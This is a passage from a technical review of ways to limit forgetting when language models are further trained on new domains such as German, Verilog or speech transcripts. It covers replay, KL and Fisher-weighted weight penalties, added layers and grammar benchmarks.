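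These results also show that forgetting is uneven. When Nemotron was adapted to German, the method most often selected the kinds of general text on which the model had worsened most without replay, at up to 2.1 times their share of the pool. But lower loss did not always mean better-preserved abilities. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model adapted to German had 6.1 points of task-based forgetting with this method and 3.9 with a fixed 32% replay share. Qwen's original training data is not public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data instead, and they think loss on that data was a poorer guide to Qwen's abilities.

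The method could also misjudge a model adapted to unpunctuated transcripts. If the model had become worse at predicting commas but its grammar was intact, edited text would still get a high score and the method would replay it.

### Text the model generates itself

A developer without the original data can have the base checkpoint write its own replay text. Marek and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a penalty that compares the adapted model's predictions with the base checkpoint's:

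$$L = L_{\text{domain}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p_{\text{base}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(v)}{p_{\text{adapted}}(v)}\right].$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions in the replay text. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the base checkpoint gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, and the adapted model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 0.23. The sum is zero if the two models' predictions are identical.

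The researchers continued pretraining a 205-million-parameter decoder on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Of the methods they compared, the penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real or generated. Ordinary next-word training on replay text came close. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, learned less than full training and forgot more, so training fewer weights does not guarantee less forgetting.

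Replaying substitute text instead of a model's original training data can increase forgetting. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether they used it with text Llama had generated or with OLMo 3's training data. But ordinary next-word training on OLMo 3's data caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that Llama had to learn this text as another new domain. Adding clean general text to a set of transcripts could have the same drawback if that text differs much from the model's original training data.

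The penalty constrains the model's predictions but lets its weights change. Its success suggests that changing the weights does harm only when it alters how the model handles general text, and that a model with spare capacity can avoid much of this effect.

### Penalties on changing the weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which protected RoBERTa in the 2020 biomedical experiments, acts on the weights themselves. It adds a penalty to the domain loss:

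$$L = L_{\text{domain}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\theta_i^*$ is its value in the base checkpoint, and $\lambda$ is the overall strength. The Fisher value $F_i$ estimates how important the weight is for general text. To calculate it, researchers run the base checkpoint on $N$ general texts and average the squared slope of the loss:

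$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

A high Fisher value means that the model's general predictions are sensitive to that weight. (Arumae and colleagues state the reverse in their text, but their formula is standard.) The Fisher values approximate the curvature of the general loss, but they ignore how weights interact.

A uniform penalty sets every $F_i$ to 1. Rongali and colleagues found that it kept BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT within 0.4 points of their base checkpoints on both general tasks. But all three ended slightly below their base checkpoints on medical inference, so the penalty prevented forgetting largely by keeping the models from learning. With Fisher values, BERT and RoBERTa kept most or all of their medical gains while losing little on the general tasks, which supports the view that forgetting depends on which weights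 change as well as how far. The smaller DistilBERT gained almost nothing, perhaps because it had fewer unimportant weights.

Arumae and colleagues also tried a uniform penalty on weight changes, and biomedical scores were 3.7% worse than with a penalty scaled by Fisher values. That comparison is hard to interpret, because a working penalty should have kept the weights close to RoBERTa's, but the cosine similarity was below 0.2.

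Too strong a penalty blocks domain learning, even when it is weighted by Fisher values. Arumae and colleagues found that values of $\lambda$ above 1 almost stopped the decline in general performance but gave poor biomedical results. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, continued training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Lithuanian with penalty strengths from 0 to $10^{12}$. At the top of the range, the model's scores were nearly the same as before training. Penalty strengths are not comparable between studies because they depend on the scale of the Fisher values.

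Without a penalty, Gemma's accuracy fell in English and often in Lithuanian too. Intermediate penalty strengths preserved the English scores and raised accuracy on five of seven Lithuanian tests. Forgetting can therefore hurt performance in the new domain when tests in that domain require older abilities. But Šliogeris and colleagues calculated the Fisher values from MMLU's multiple-choice questions, so the penalty may partly have protected Gemma's ability to answer that type of question. They used perplexity to measure what they call linguistic fluency, and did not test grammar separately.

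Lowering the learning rate in the early layers limits weight change without using any general text. In Arumae and colleagues' experiments, this preserved RoBERTa's general scores but held back its biomedical learning. At the strongest setting, the input layer was almost frozen, with a learning rate about 250,000 times lower than the top layer's. Unlike the Fisher penalty, this method restrains every weight in a layer equally, including those that matter little for general text.

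### New layers beside protected old ones

Adding layers gives a model room for domain knowledge without overwriting its original weights. *ADEPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured each layer's importance by bypassing it and recording how much the loss on general text rose. The early layers were generally the most important. The researchers copied the least important layers and trained the copies, which made up about 15% of the parameters. Each copy's output started at zero, so the enlarged model initially behaved exactly like the original.

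Within the copies, parts that mattered more for general text learned more slowly. If $I$ is a part's importance, its learning rate is

$$\eta = 2(1-I)\,\eta_{\text{base}}.$$

An importance of 0.9 gives a fifth of the base rate, and an importance of 0.1 gives 1.8 times the base rate.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after training on medical text in several languages. LLaMA-Pro also adds layers and freezes the old ones, but it spaces the new layers evenly.

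| Version | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of three medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 65.3 | 46.9 |
| All weights trained | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| All weights trained, with replay | 60.0 | 62.2 |
| LoRA | 64.3 | 54.4 |
| LLaMA-Pro | 64.2 | 53.7 |
| ADEPT | 65.2 | 63.3 |

LLaMA-Pro and LoRA preserved most of the general score but achieved less than half the medical gain from full training. ADEPT achieved all of full training's medical gain with almost no loss in the general score. Replay helped surprisingly little, possibly because the replayed general text differed from Llama's original training data.

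ADEPT's success is consistent with the idea that domain learning and general ability compete for the same weights. It doesn't show whether the extra capacity, the choice of layers or the varied learning rates mattered most. Zhang and colleagues tested a version without new layers, but its five reported scores for the smallest Qwen3 model are identical to LoRA's, which is probably a mistake in the table.

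Overwriting can't fully explain forgetting, because models can lose accuracy even when their original weights are frozen. LLaMA-Pro, which trains only newly added layers, lowered the same Qwen3 model's MMLU score from 62.6 to 59.8. The new layers change the vectors that later layers receive, so the old weights may no longer produce the right answer.

### Domain text from the start

Including domain text in the original pretraining can also reduce the changes needed in adaptation. In 2026, researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of them from a small collection of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. They then trained each model further on the same collection. Loss on unseen domain text was 0.8 to 2.0% lower than in models trained on the collection only in the later stage. In the chemistry experiment, the models with chemistry text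 in their pretraining also forgot less of the general text, probably because they had less left to learn during adaptation.

Replay did not make up for introducing the domain text late. On music, early inclusion without replay gave a lower domain loss than late adaptation with 10% replay, and the advantage persisted when both used 10% or 20% replay. This comparison measured domain learning rather than forgetting, and none of the tests covered grammar. Early inclusion led to overfitting through repetition when the collection had only 3 million tokens, and it is impractical for most developers because they start from a finished model whose pretraining they can't repeat.

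### Remedies tested on grammar

Researchers have judged most of these remedies by loss, knowledge or reasoning. Arumae and colleagues included CoLA, but they reported the protected models' results only as an average over five tasks. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence, though for a change of language rather than domain. The researchers trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa from scratch on 600 million tokens of English, then on the same amount of German or Finnish, making six passes through each. They tracked English BLiMP accuracy throughout.

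After the switch, the models rapidly lost their English, and their final perplexity suggested that they had forgotten almost everything. Alternating batches of English with the new language prevented the loss completely. Elastic weight consolidation preserved part of the English, but when English was the second language instead, the penalty made the models much worse at it. Keeping German or Finnish at its original level raised the loss on English by about 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by 4.5. Training for eight times as many passes did not overcome this limit.

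Replay and weight penalties can therefore protect grammar as well as knowledge. But half of the later training text was English, a far larger share than in most replay mixtures, and training on German displaces English grammar much more directly than training on transcripts of English phone calls would. The experiment also supports using minimal pairs to measure the damage, because GLUE scores fell less than BLiMP scores. Constantinescu and colleagues attribute this difference to the renewed exposure to English during fine-tuning.

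*Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026) also compared plain training with elastic weight consolidation, using a two-layer GPT-2. It measured how similar the model's hidden states stayed on 20 sentences per language, which doesn't show whether the model kept its grammatical ability.

### Cleaning the transcripts

Replay can offset a loss without showing what caused it. Edited general text contains commas, capitals and standard grammar, so replaying it could restore the model's use of any of them. Cleaning the transcripts one feature at a time would test specific causes, but none of these studies of remedies did so.

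Restoring capitals and punctuation, which the French group recommended but did not try, would show whether their absence caused the loss. Restoration software makes mistakes, so some hand-corrected transcripts would be a useful check.

A developer could test the effect of recognition errors by filtering the transcripts. Many speech recognition systems estimate how likely each word is to be right, so passages with a low average could be dropped. But those passages probably contain more overlapping speech, unfamiliar accents and rare names, so the filter would also change the mix of speakers and topics. It would also miss some errors, because the software can give a high score to a fluent mistake such as "less time" for "Leicester". A fair comparison needs human transcripts of the dropped passages. If adding those passages back as machine transcripts lowers BLiMP accuracy but adding the human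 transcripts does not, the recognition errors are the likely cause.
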